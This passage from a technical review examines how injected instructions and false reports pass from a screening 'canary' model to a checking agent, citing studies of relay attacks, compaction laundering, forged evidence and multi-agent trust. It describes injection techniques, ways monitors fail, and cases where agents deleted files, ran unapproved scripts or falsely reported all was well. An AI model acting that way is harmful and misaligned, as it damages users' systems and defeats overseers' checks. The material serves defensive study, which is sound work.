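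| Share flagged (median of six models) | Familiar applications: usual data | Familiar: with matched negatives | New applications: usual data | New: with matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
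| Attacks that fooled the agent | 91% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

The last row uses a stricter threshold, set so that the probe flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the new examples removed most false alarms and barely reduced detection. False alarms also fell in new applications, but the probe missed many more attacks that lacked the usual formatting.

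The improvement also depends on which look-alikes are in the training data. These all imitated one attack format, and when the researchers put harmless notices into two other formats, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. A plain text filter also benefited from the new examples, so the method isn't limited to probes. The researchers used only AgentDojo and didn't test adaptive attacks on the probes.

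Anyone testing a canary can build the same comparisons. For the package update, the clean twin is the same diff without the README note. A look-alike could be a README that tells automated build tools which tests to run. A harmless instruction could be a normal installation command. The harmless conversations in GitHub Next's dataset are already clean twins, but its description mentions no look-alikes.

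The threshold can change the result as much as the data does. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless items from how well it decides what to block. A detector can rank well and still block too much. In Kale and Vishwanath's tests, the standard probe at its default threshold sent 315,000 of every million tool outputs in familiar applications to the slower check, while the improved probe sent 74,000. But when the researchers set the threshold using a new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the improved probe caught 74%.

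Testers can also make a detector look better than it is by choosing the threshold on the same data they use to evaluate it. Liu did this and acknowledges that it favours the detectors, since an operator must choose the threshold in advance. A fairer test sets the threshold on one sample of the operator's normal traffic, then measures misses and false alarms on another, with separate figures for the look-alikes.

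## How does an injected instruction pass through the canary to the checking agent?

An attack can pass through the canary to the checking agent if the canary writes its report in free text. The attacker's instruction can end up in the report, and the checking agent may then follow it. The attacker therefore doesn't need direct access to the checking agent.

Canaries that act as readers are the most exposed, because the main agent works from their summaries. A canary that acts as a gate has the same weakness if a model reads its explanation along with its verdict. Canary outputs a structured record of the decision and the votes, and GitHub Next tells developers to base later steps on the decision and not to use the detectors' reasoning text.

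### The package update in four stages

Suppose a canary summarises the package diff for a main agent that can approve releases. The README note has to get through four stages to do harm:

1. The canary sees the note, because it receives the whole diff.
2. The canary writes the note's demand into its summary. It may copy the wording or restate it, for example as advice that reviewers needn't mention the settings file.
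3. The main agent reads the summary in its prompt, next to its own instructions.
4. The main agent acts on the demand by ignoring the install script and approving the release.

The chance of harm is the product of the chances at each stage, where the bar means "given that":

P(acted on) = P(seen) × P(written | seen) × P(read | written) × P(acted on | read)

A developer who measures only the final harm can't tell which stage stopped an attack. If the canary left the injected instruction out of its summary, even a main agent that would have obeyed it would be safe. But if the main agent read the instruction and refused, the same attack could succeed against a weaker main agent.

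The instruction can survive without its original wording. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes agents that store either the attacker's content or a derivative that keeps its meaning, which other agents then read. A filter that searches the canary's report for phrases from the README may miss a restatement. The restatement may also sound more trustworthy than the original. The README note addresses automated reviewers and claims priority over their instructions, which should make a careful model suspicious. But a canary might restate the same demand in the neutral tone of a normal summary. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, so that tone could help the attacker.

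### What makes the checking agent vulnerable

The relay depends on four conditions, and the canary's free-text output is one of them. A one-word verdict has no room for an order.

The checking agent also reads the canary's report in the same context as its own instructions, so it has the same difficulty separating instructions from data as it would with a web page. It may also trust another agent more than a web page. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models would run a harmful command when another agent asked them to. Every model did, including models that had refused the same command from a user or a retrieved document. The requesting agent sent the command without any attempt at persuasion. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. But a main agent that does well on ordinary injection tests could still be vulnerable to its own canary.

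A third condition is that the checking agent has some power to misuse, such as access to tools or control over what the main agent sees.

Finally, an injected instruction passes through most easily when nothing marks the canary's report as untrusted. The best evidence for this comes from long-running agents. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window, the software has a model summarise the earlier part, and the agent continues from the summary. This step, called compaction, resembles a reader canary's relay because a model condenses text that may include an attack and an agent then relies on the result.

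In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated banking agent the same summaries in two ways. When the summary appeared as a message from the user, the agent transferred money to the attacker in 34 of 64 runs. When it appeared as a tool result between markers, the agent did so in 5 of 64. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, both wrote the summaries and acted as the agent.

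The software can also lose the record of who said what before the summary is written. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared nine coding agents. Five of them turn the conversation into a single plain text before summarising it. With those five, an approval that an attacker had planted in a document appeared in the summary as the user's own in 87% to 100% of cases. The other four keep the speaker of each message in a separate field, and their rate was zero. Their summaries often included the planted command too, but as something the agent had read in a document.

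A warning in the summarising model's prompt stopped only 13% to 25% of the false attributions. A program that compared the summary's claims about the user with the user's real messages caught 77%, and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content. This suggests that the software around a canary should attach the "untrusted" label and keep it outside the text the canary writes, because a compromised canary could write whatever label the attacker wanted.

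### The Kill-Chain Canaries study

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured the four stages separately and called them exposed, persisted, relayed and executed. The canaries in the title are canary tokens, which are unique strings. Each planted instruction contained one, and a program recorded how far it travelled.

Of the study's 764 runs, conducted in March 2026 with five models, 428 tested an attack with no added defence, 80 combined an attack with a defence, and 256 were clean controls. In the two-agent relay, Agent A opened a web page that contained an attack and saved a summary to a shared memory. Agent B read the memory and could send a report by email. Agent A's summary serves the same function as a canary's report, although Agent A isn't strictly a canary because it has tools for opening pages and writing to memory.

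| Model | Token reached the shared memory | Token appeared in Agent B's outgoing action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Every model was exposed to every attack in these tests, and Agent B acted whenever the token reached the shared memory. The models therefore differed at the step where Agent A wrote the summary. The two Claude models left the instruction out and still completed all their legitimate tasks.

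A model's resistance to attacks by one route poorly predicted its resistance by another. DeepSeek resisted all 24 attacks that were already in memory at the start of the session, but followed all eight that arrived in a tool's output. An operator who tested it only with stored text would have concluded that it was safe. Wang suspects that DeepSeek gives more weight to live tool results than to stored records, but couldn't confirm this from the model's behaviour alone.

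In some runs, the compromised agent sent the correct report to the correct person and then sent a second one to the attacker, the kind of side effect that Chang and colleagues warn about.

### Why the added defences failed

Wang tried three defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, separately and together. A keyword filter scanned whatever an agent wrote to memory, a second model checked outgoing tool requests, and a formatting step put markers around documents. None of them prevented any attacks in the relay or in the test with poisoned tool output, where each group had eight runs. With the markers, GPT-4o-mini's success at its real task also fell from 63% to 50%, but that is a drop from five successes to four.

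According to Wang, each defence failed because it covered the wrong channel. The second model checked outgoing content, so it missed the attack that came in with the tool results. The markers were meant for documents and didn't cover the response to a tool call, where the attack arrived. The keyword filter couldn't detect an attack that was in memory before the session began.

This explains the second model's failure well, but the other two less well. In the relay, Agent A had to write the instruction to memory, which the filter checked, and the filter still missed it. In later tests with PDF files, the same filter stopped every attack. A keyword filter passes anything that lacks its keywords, so the wording may have mattered more than the channel. Wang also describes the markers as being placed around tool results, which is where the attack was.

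A defender's list of the routes by which text reaches the main agent should include the canary's own report, which is easy to forget. A scanner that reads only the original diff, or only the main agent's tool calls, never examines that report. Covering this route isn't enough on its own, so the tests should also include the same instruction in several wordings.

### How far the results can be trusted

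The groups in the relay test are small, so the attack success rates are uncertain. Eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 68%, and GPT-5-mini's 3 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a rate anywhere from 5% to 36%. For the two Claude models together, Wang gives a range of 0% to 8%. All the runs used one type of task, summarising a document and emailing the result, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. This made repeated runs less independent than assumed in calculating these ranges, which may therefore be too narrow.

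The attacks were undisguised orders, which should be the easiest kind for a summarising model to recognise and leave out. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

The token is also an imperfect measure, because the program would record the attacker's instruction as gone if a summary restated it without the token, and as surviving if a summary quoted it and warned against it. Wang describes the Claude summaries as accurate and free of the attack, but the published counts are for the token. A summary can also be false without containing any trace of the attacker's demand. In one test in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), planted text distorted 96% of security log summaries, although the explicit verdict the attacker wanted rarely appeared in them.

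### Who writes the report and who reads it

In April 2026 Wang added 186 runs with PDF and audio files, which brought the total to 950. Some of these runs paired different models, with only three runs per pair. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summary and GPT-4o-mini read it, no token reached the shared memory. With the roles reversed, Haiku followed the attack in two of the three runs.

Wang tentatively suggests that Haiku filters attacks when it writes but not when it reads. This is doubtful because, in the earlier tests with an attack already stored in memory, Haiku read the poisoned record 20 times and never acted on it. Perhaps Haiku is more likely to follow an attack summarized in another model's words than a raw one, or the result of two cases out of three may have been chance. Either way, an operator shouldn't assume that a model that writes clean reports will also read other models'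 reports safely.

Tests with GPT-4o-mini also hint that wording matters. The model summarized a PDF with visible attack text, then read its own summary as Agent B. The token reached Agent B in all three runs, but Agent B never acted on the injected order. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o-mini acted on the order all three times. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the order word for word, while GPT-4o-mini weakened it by paraphrasing. With so few runs, this is only a hypothesis.

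### Newer models tend to label the instruction

The closest later evidence comes from Fei and colleagues, who studied compaction and did not repeat Wang's experiment. The newer models they used to summarise, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, kept the attacker's account number more often than GPT-4o-mini did, but flagged it as part of an injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. Similarly, in live sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5's summaries kept the account number in 19 of 20 sessions and recorded the instruction as one the agent had declined.

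A count like Wang's would include these summaries as failures because the attacker's details survived. A labelled quotation may be more useful to a checking agent than a clean summary, because it shows that somebody attempted an attack. But it also exposes the agent to the attacker's words, so the protection depends on whether the agent heeds the label.

Fei and colleagues measured how much a warning in the summary helps. A model read each summary and wrote a policy, a list of the actions the banking agent could take. This is close to what a checking agent does when it decides what to admit. When a summary kept the attacker's bank account, the account appeared in the policy in 7 of 230 cases if the summary also contained a warning word such as "suspicious" or "injection", and in 349 of 536 cases if it did not.

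Some of that gap probably reflects other differences between the summaries, so the researchers also ran a controlled test in which they added one warning sentence to summaries and changed nothing else. The warning reduced the share of policies that named the attacker's account from 61% to 39%.

The summarising prompt also affects whether an injected instruction gets through. Fei and colleagues tested various agents' compaction prompts. With the prompt from Gemini CLI, the summaries said the system had blocked the attacker's transfer, and the policy named the account in 3 of 20 cases. With the prompt from OpenHands, the summaries listed the transfer as pending work, and the policy named the account in 9 of 11. Under many compaction prompts, the model must preserve exact names and numbers, including the attacker's. An operator who asks a canary for a complete and faithful summary may have the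 same problem.

The newer models were reliable at flagging instructions, but mostly left planted false data unflagged.

### What summarising can be relied on to do

Together, the two studies suggest that a capable summarising model will often remove an obvious instruction or warn about it, which can protect a weaker agent that reads the summary. But the studies covered particular models, tasks and attacks, and this protection is not guaranteed. The model has to recognise the attack and decide what to do with it, and the attacker's text can influence both steps.

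Attacks on the open web currently succeed less often against summarising models than Wang's test attacks did. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found about 15,300 injected instructions on web pages and in server responses, and tested the practical risk in 5,200 summarisation trials with 13 models. Models followed the instructions in at most 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Structure may help because the model can see that an instruction is in a comment or a metadata field. An operator could therefore give a canary the structured page instead of stripped text.

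These low rates don't show that a canary would resist a targeted attack. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and the most common one is a request for random numbers. Few of the people who wrote the instructions were trying to get them through a particular system's summary.

An operator can measure how often a canary passes on injected instructions by planting harmless test instructions in realistic content and reading the canary's reports. It helps to count separately the reports that leave the instruction out, those that quote it with a warning, and those that present it as advice or a task. The third kind is the dangerous one, and searching for the instruction's original wording won't reliably find it. The operator should then give reports of the last two kinds to the main agent, because it may react differently to a canary's report than to the raw document.

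### Rates of injection between agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed early on that a planted instruction can copy itself from agent to agent. They built chains of agents with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page and others worked on the result. The attack's success rate was about 20% lower when agents saw only part of the earlier messages, because one agent that failed to pass on the instruction broke the chain. Under those conditions, an instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got beyond two agents. A canary and a checking agent are only two agents, so restricting the message history may not be enough to protect them.

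GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising attacks, but once compromised it also copied and carried them out more accurately. A weak canary may garble an instruction that a stronger one would pass on intact. Lee and Tiwari also tried a tag that tells later agents a message came from another agent, not the user. The tag wasn't enough alone, but it worked well with other defences.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four ways of injecting instructions through messages between agents in a six-agent system that analyses company filings. The attacks succeeded 26% to 36% of the time, or 31% on average. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

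The 31% is unsuitable as a general estimate because of how they obtained it. They wrote 50 attacks for each method and revised the ones that failed early on. They ran each method on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported only the highest of the three rates for each method. The 31% is the average of those highest rates, so it may be higher than any single model's average. Several of the attack definitions also start from an agent that the attacker has already compromised. If the tests worked that way, the rate covers only the final step of the relay.

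The whole attack would then be less likely to succeed. If a canary wrote the instruction into 15% of its reports, as GPT-5-mini did, and the checking agent obeyed 31% of those, about 5% of attacks would succeed. The two rates come from different models and tasks, so this only illustrates how they combine.

Paul and Nandy report that signing every message between agents, with a record of where it came from, reduced the average rate from 31% to 2.8%. A signature alone seems unlikely to protect a checking agent from its canary, because it proves which agent sent a message, and a compromised canary would put a valid signature on its own report. The record of origin could help if the checking agent limits what it does with anything derived from a stranger's text. It is also puzzling that a filter that checked every message entering or leaving an agent, looking specifically for instructions, left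 the rate at 31%.

Success rates over longer chains vary widely with the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts the Morris II experiment, in which researchers wrote an email designed to make AI assistants reproduce it in their own messages. Over 20 relays, the attack's success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *AgentWorm* (2026), by contrast, an attack that depended on each model generating new text lost some of its meaning as it was passed on, which limited how far it spread. The rewriting also made the attack harder to find by searching for an exact string. A canary rewrites the attacker's instruction only once, in its report to the checking agent, so the instruction has little opportunity to degrade.

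## Can a canary's report mislead the checking agent without carrying any instruction?

Yes, a report can mislead by leaving something out or by stating something false. If the canary's report on the package update omits the new line in package.json, a main agent that relies on the report may approve the release while following its own instructions correctly.

| What is wrong with the report | How it might look in the package update |
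|---|---|
| It omits a danger | "This release updates the README." |
| It states a false fact | "Nothing runs during installation." |
| It presents the attacker's claim as the canary's own finding | The README claims that the maintainers reviewed the release, and the report says "The maintainers reviewed this release." |

The last report accurately repeats the README but drops the words "according to the README".

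Such a report is most dangerous under these conditions:

- The checking agent has no independent access to the evidence.
- It trusts the report more than it would trust the raw content.
- The record of where each claim came from has disappeared.

### Why a detector for instructions finds nothing

A detector for injected instructions looks for text that tells a model to do something. "This release updates the README" tells nobody to do anything, and it is even true. A better detector would have the same problem. Let R(x) be the canary's report on content x, and suppose that the canary writes the same report about a harmful update h and a harmless update s:

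R(h) = R(s)

Because the two updates produce the same report, R(h) = R(s), any detector f that reads only the report must give both the same result. So must the checking agent, because the line that distinguishes the updates is in the diff, which neither of them reads.

A report can also influence its reader through differences in wording too small to trigger an alarm. Wang, Goyal and colleagues measured this with hostile language in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026). They simulated 200 pairs of online discussions between agents running GPT-4o-mini. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. Later agents read the message they were answering and a running summary of the discussion. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

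Every summary scored below the threshold. But later messages averaged 0.141 in the hostile discussions and 0.001 in the constructive ones. The researchers call the difference the sub-threshold propagation gap:

gap = (average toxicity after a passed summary, hostile discussion) − (average toxicity after a passed summary, constructive discussion)

The summaries account for only part of the 0.140 gap, because the agents also read one message in its original wording. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097. In a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B, it was only 0.015, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

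Cleaning the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086 to 0.103, because the filter acts only on text above the threshold. Cleaning hostile messages before the model summarised them reduced the gap to less than 0.001, although this probably also cleaned the messages the agents read directly.

This study is the loosest match in this section to a canary and a checking agent, because its agents were chatting rather than making security decisions, and it tested a hostile tone rather than a false fact. But it shows that a classifier can pass a summary that still changes its reader's behaviour. A defender could likewise remove a suspected injection before the canary reads the diff, but that wouldn't help if the canary overlooks the install script.

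### What an omission costs

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an omission much like the one in the package update. The researchers had a user ask an agent to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool. One sub-agent inspected the tool's script and read a comment saying that the "safe" cleanup was dangerous, as well as a command that deleted every directory with a certain name. It recommended the cleanup anyway and didn't flag the script.

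*Audit Without Verification* (2026) measures how much an omission matters. An auditor model had to identify where an injection entered a chain of agents, using either the agents' reports or the raw documentation. The table separates cases where at least one agent named the true entry point from cases where none did.

| Agents in the chain | True entry point in the reports? | Auditor correct, using reports | Auditor correct, using raw documentation |
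|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 60.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 69.4% |

The reports were about as useful as the documentation when they contained the answer, and for the Haiku chain they were more useful. The auditor almost always failed when the answer was missing from the reports, although the same model could usually find it in the documentation. The Haiku chain's average accuracy was about 63% with either source, so an operator who compared only the averages would have seen no problem. The split into cases was exploratory. An auditor looking for a cause also has a different job from a checking agent deciding what to admit, but both can use only what the reports contain.

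Ordinary code can close this gap, but only for facts the defender already knows are important. In the package update, a program can compare the script settings in the old and new package.json files and report to the main agent whether the release adds an install script. Neither the canary's report nor the README's text can change the result. This comparison would have found the changed line in the compromised Cline release, but it would not have shown whether the change was malicious.

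The program can also list every changed file and block the release if the report omits any of them. This catches omitted files, but not false descriptions of files.

### When a strong agent relies on a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested whether a capable agent detects when a forgery has misled a weaker one. They wrote 180 short fictional passages, each with a question that had two possible answers. The agents had to find the answer in a collection of files that always included the genuine record and at least one forged document supporting the wrong answer. Most forgeries had a date that didn't fit and lacked an archive reference, deliberate flaws that a careful reader could notice.

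The researchers used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a simple test program of their own. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to others, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the sub-agent. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol relied on GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how often the final answer changed from the correct one to the forged one. A dash means the researchers report no result.

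| System and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads them | Strong model relies on the weaker one | Strong model relies on an equally strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 of 180 | 22 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, several kinds of forgery | 1 of 180 | 136 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 of 180 | 58 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
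| Test program, repeated false claim | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |
| Codex, false correction notice | 172 of 180 | – | 180 of 180 | – |
| Claude Code, false correction without the flaws | 175 of 180 | – | 173 of 180 | – |

In the first four rows, the strong model hardly ever accepted the forgery when it read the files itself, but often did when it relied on a weaker model. It made almost no errors with an equally strong sub-agent, so delegation alone didn't cause them. Neither product made any errors when the files contained no forgery.

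The title's claim is a little too strong. With several kinds of forgery, the system made 75 errors and the weaker model alone made 136, so a strong orchestrator may have prevented some errors. The last two rows also show that giving a strong model the original files helps only if the forgery has a flaw that the model notices.

An explicit instruction to automated readers failed wherever the researchers tested it. The successful texts looked like ordinary records and asked for nothing.

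Claude Code's logs include the sub-agent's reports, so Wang and Mannby could check what the reports left out. In the test with several kinds of forgery, Opus 5 pointed out the missing archive reference all 180 times when it read the files itself. Haiku mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. The final answer was wrong in 54 of the 84 cases (64%) where the report left out this warning sign, and in 21 of the 96 (22%) where the report included it. Even a report with the warning was therefore far less protective than the files. With the false expert note, leaving out the warning made no clear difference, so omission can't explain all the errors.

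Another possible reason is that an agent checks less after it has delegated the reading. Opus 5 used tools in 6.3 turns on average when it read the files itself and in 3.2 when it delegated. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had removed its file tools in the delegated runs. But the attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent could check the claim with a quick search. In package review, a main agent might therefore do better if it can get specific facts about the release from a program.

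The way a report arrives can change how much the agent trusts it. The same forged report convinced the orchestrator in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result, but in only 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Across 18 models, those that best resisted a peer's unsupported claim also tended to be the most likely to accept a forged document. An agent that ignores another agent's unsupported claim may therefore still trust a false report that looks like evidence.

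In a separate simulation, one agent wrote a report and another model, called the aggregator, used it to answer the question. When the reporting agent had believed the attacker, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. Even models that the attacker had failed to mislead directly repeated it. This is less surprising given that the story was fictional and the aggregator had no other way to find the answer. When given the source, the same five aggregators made no errors in 780 cases.

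Giving a main agent the source also exposes it to any injection there, which a separate reading agent is supposed to prevent. Wang and Mannby tried two less drastic measures in a real coding agent, with 40 runs each. Without a defence, 15 runs ended with the forged answer. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and adding a verifier with a general warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. A program can check that a quotation appears in the named file, but not that the canary quoted everything important.

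This experiment closely resembles a canary setup in that Claude Code's orchestrator couldn't open the files and had to rely on a report. But the sub-agent could use search tools, and its job was to answer a question, not to look for attacks. A canary warned specifically about forged evidence might report better than Haiku did. Repeated tests of the same fact also gave different results 13% of the time.

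### When nobody can tell who made a claim

A report can include every important fact and still mislead if it no longer shows where a claim came from. Dabirsiaghi's *Compaction Laundering* gives an example from a live session with the coding agent pi. The agent read a setup guide, inspected the script the guide recommended and refused to run it. It noted that the script downloaded a program over an unencrypted connection and registered the computer with an outside service.

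The software then summarised the conversation. The summary kept both concerns but added that the user had approved the script, a claim that came from a line the attacker had planted in the guide. When the user asked what came next, the agent ran the script. In a matching session without the planted line, it asked for permission. Over the whole live test, the attack succeeded in 3 of 6 sessions with the planted line and in none of the 5 without it. The samples are small, and the script was a harmless stand-in.

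A program that checks whether the report mentions the dangerous script would have passed this summary. The program would also have to check the claim that the user had approved the script. The comparison program described earlier does this by checking whether a claim resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote. An earlier version accepted only exact matches and rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate content, because good summaries rephrase what people say. Dabirsiaghi has not tested the improved version against an adaptive attacker, who could imitate the user's wording.

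A false claim about the user's wishes can also keep a reviewer away from the evidence. In another test, planted text falsely suggested that the user wanted a certain folder left alone. Agents that read the summary avoided the folder in 92% of their plans, compared with 98% when the user had made the request and 6% when nobody had. A review agent would probably never open such a folder, even if it contained a backdoor.

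Summarising the text again doesn't remove a claim like this. Dabirsiaghi ran 54 chains of five summaries, and in every chain the planted claim was in both the first and last summaries or in neither. A second canary that reads only the first one's report therefore probably wouldn't correct the claim.

Planted claims succeeded much less often when the summarising model could check them. In one experiment, the conversation contained a thorough security review that ended in a refusal, and in some runs the planted text claimed that the agent had already verified the script. The agent ran the script in only 1 of 50 runs, 10 of which contained no planted text. Some summaries included a note that the claimed verification didn't match the rest of the conversation. The summarising model had no similar way to check a claim about what the user had approved.

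Source labels keep some of this information with each claim. Dabirsiaghi recommends storing the text and its source in separate fields and keeping both each time a model summarises the material again. In the package update, the label would show that the claim about the maintainers' review came from the README, which the attacker may have written.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more detailed system that records each claim's source, evidence, history and degree of support as it moves between agents. But the system doesn't verify or block claims, so a well-labelled claim can still be false. Labels also can't reveal what an agent left out, because they are attached only to the claims it reported. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that many systems record sources or tool calls, but few connect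 those records to individual claims across several agents.

The summariser in Dabirsiaghi's study is only partly like a canary, because it also summarises the user's own messages and the agent treats the summary as its memory. The false claim in the study was about permission, while a canary's false report would more often be about safety. A main agent may be more sceptical of a separate canary than of its own memory, if the software keeps the canary's report apart from the user's messages.

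### Why a second canary may not correct the first

Two canaries that read the same diff also read the same README, so one false claim can mislead both. This can happen even if they don't share the weaknesses that make detectors' votes correlated. If a forgery has no visible flaw, even two excellent canaries may agree on the wrong answer.

In one case that Mao and colleagues describe, a user asked for a list of Python best practices from a local page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. An orchestrator running MiniMax-M3 gave the job to a sub-agent, which deleted the file and returned the list. The orchestrator then asked a second sub-agent to verify the work. That agent read the same page, confirmed that the headings and topics were correct, and also followed the deletion instruction. Both sub-agents ran MiniMax-M2.5.

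The record of the run contradicted both sub-agents, but the orchestrator kept relying on them. Its final answer presented the list and didn't mention the missing file. The verifier had checked whether the list matched the page, but nobody had looked for other changes.

This case is one of 27,826 valid runs in the researchers' benchmark, TrustFork. In each task, an orchestrator that couldn't inspect or change the files itself worked with up to four sub-agents. The researchers gave one sub-agent a harmful goal or told it to ignore risks, while the others worked for the user. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted the risky response or let it guide the work in 72% of runs on average, with rates from 48% to 100% across 16 combinations of orchestrator and software.

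Asking more sub-agents had limited benefit. Consulting all four, instead of letting the orchestrator choose whom to ask, raised the share of tasks with evidence against the risky response from 16% to 35%, but it also raised the share with evidence supporting that response from 39% to 65%. With all four consulted, a safer response was available in 84% of the tasks where one sub-agent recommended a dangerous action, but it determined the outcome in only 25%.

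The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a sub-agent of the same model family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from a different family. This supports choosing a second canary from a different company, although both canaries would still read the attacker's text.

Trust also depended on labels unrelated to the evidence. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 75% of tasks, up from 26%. In tests with MiniMax-M3, proving that the labels were genuine slightly or moderately increased the final harm in all three software systems. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three systems. An operator should therefore not treat proof of a canary's identity as proof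 that its report is true.

A warning can also fail to arrive. In one case, a sub-agent started to inspect an archive, but a rate limit prevented its result from reaching the orchestrator. Another sub-agent installed the archive anyway, and the orchestrator checked only that the expected files existed. A canary system that fails closed would stop when the report is missing.

TrustFork is a closer match for the checking agent than for the canary, because its results are more informative about an agent that has to choose between conflicting reports without seeing the evidence. They don't show how often an attacker's text would compromise a canary, since TrustFork's sub-agents could change files and the researchers made one of them unreliable on purpose. A language model scored the runs, and it agreed with human experts on whether the risky sub-agent had stayed in control in 92.7% of 96 sampled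 runs.

Independent evidence must come from a source the attacker's text can't influence. In another TrustFork case, a verifier followed a planted instruction, made a configuration file writable by everyone and then reported that all was well, and the orchestrator accepted the report. A short program could have read the file's permissions and found the change. For the package update, the project's public source code can provide independent evidence, if the attacker doesn't control it too.

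Any such check needs to finish before the main agent acts. In TrustFork runs where all four sub-agents responded and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk persisted in 13% of tasks when that evidence came before the first action and in 57% when it came after.

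## How far does restricting the canary's output protect the checking agent?

A canary that can return only a few fixed answers can't send the checking agent a written instruction, because none of those answers is an instruction. It can still return the wrong answer, and the harm that does depends on the format and on whether the main agent then reads the original content.

### From a free summary to an unreadable reference

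The table runs from the loosest format to the tightest and shows what a main agent might receive about the package update.

| Format | What the main agent receives | What a compromised canary can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Free summary | Several sentences about the release | Pass on an instruction or any false story |
| Structured fields | Files changed: 2. Adds install script: no. Risk (0–10): 1 | Fill in false values |
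| Multiple choice | "Documentation change", from a list of five | Pick the wrong item |
| One-word verdict | "Harmless" | Return the wrong word |
| Symbolic reference | The name of a variable that holds a summary | Write anything in the variable, which the main agent can't read |

*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a defence with the loosest kind of output restriction. A model without tools summarises every tool result for the model with tools. The summarising model is prompted to leave out long quotations, untrusted web addresses and anything that resembles an instruction. Nothing enforces these rules except the model's own compliance, which an injection tries to undermine.

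A structured output protects the checking agent only as well as its least restricted field. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four types of field: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. It excludes free text, so a record with a "notes" field would not qualify even if every other field did. It also limits the length of lists, since a long enough series of values could encode a message.

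In their bug-fixing agent, a quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and the suspicious lines of code. It identifies each file by number, and a program looks up the path in a list compiled beforehand. This is safe because the person who reported the bug didn't name the files. In the package update, the attacker may have named the files, so the path the program looks up could carry the attacker's words to the main agent.

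*The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a product in which the main agent writes several rounds of multiple-choice questions and the quarantined model answers each with only a number. If the task needs a name or identifier, the software keeps it out of the main agent's context until the final response. When the method fails, the software asks a person to decide. Iskhakov says this rarely happens but gives no measurements.

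*L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports and uses a temporary subagent to read the web page. The subagent has no access to the network or project files and returns one of three allowed words. The system then discards the subagent.

### How much information an answer can carry

One answer chosen from k options carries at most

log₂(k) bits

where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. *L3M*'s three-word menu carries up to 1.58 bits, a list of five options 2.32 bits, and a score from 0 to 10 (eleven options) 3.46 bits.

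Repeated questions add up. With n answers from k options each, a compromised canary can choose among kⁿ combinations, so twenty yes-or-no answers allow

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

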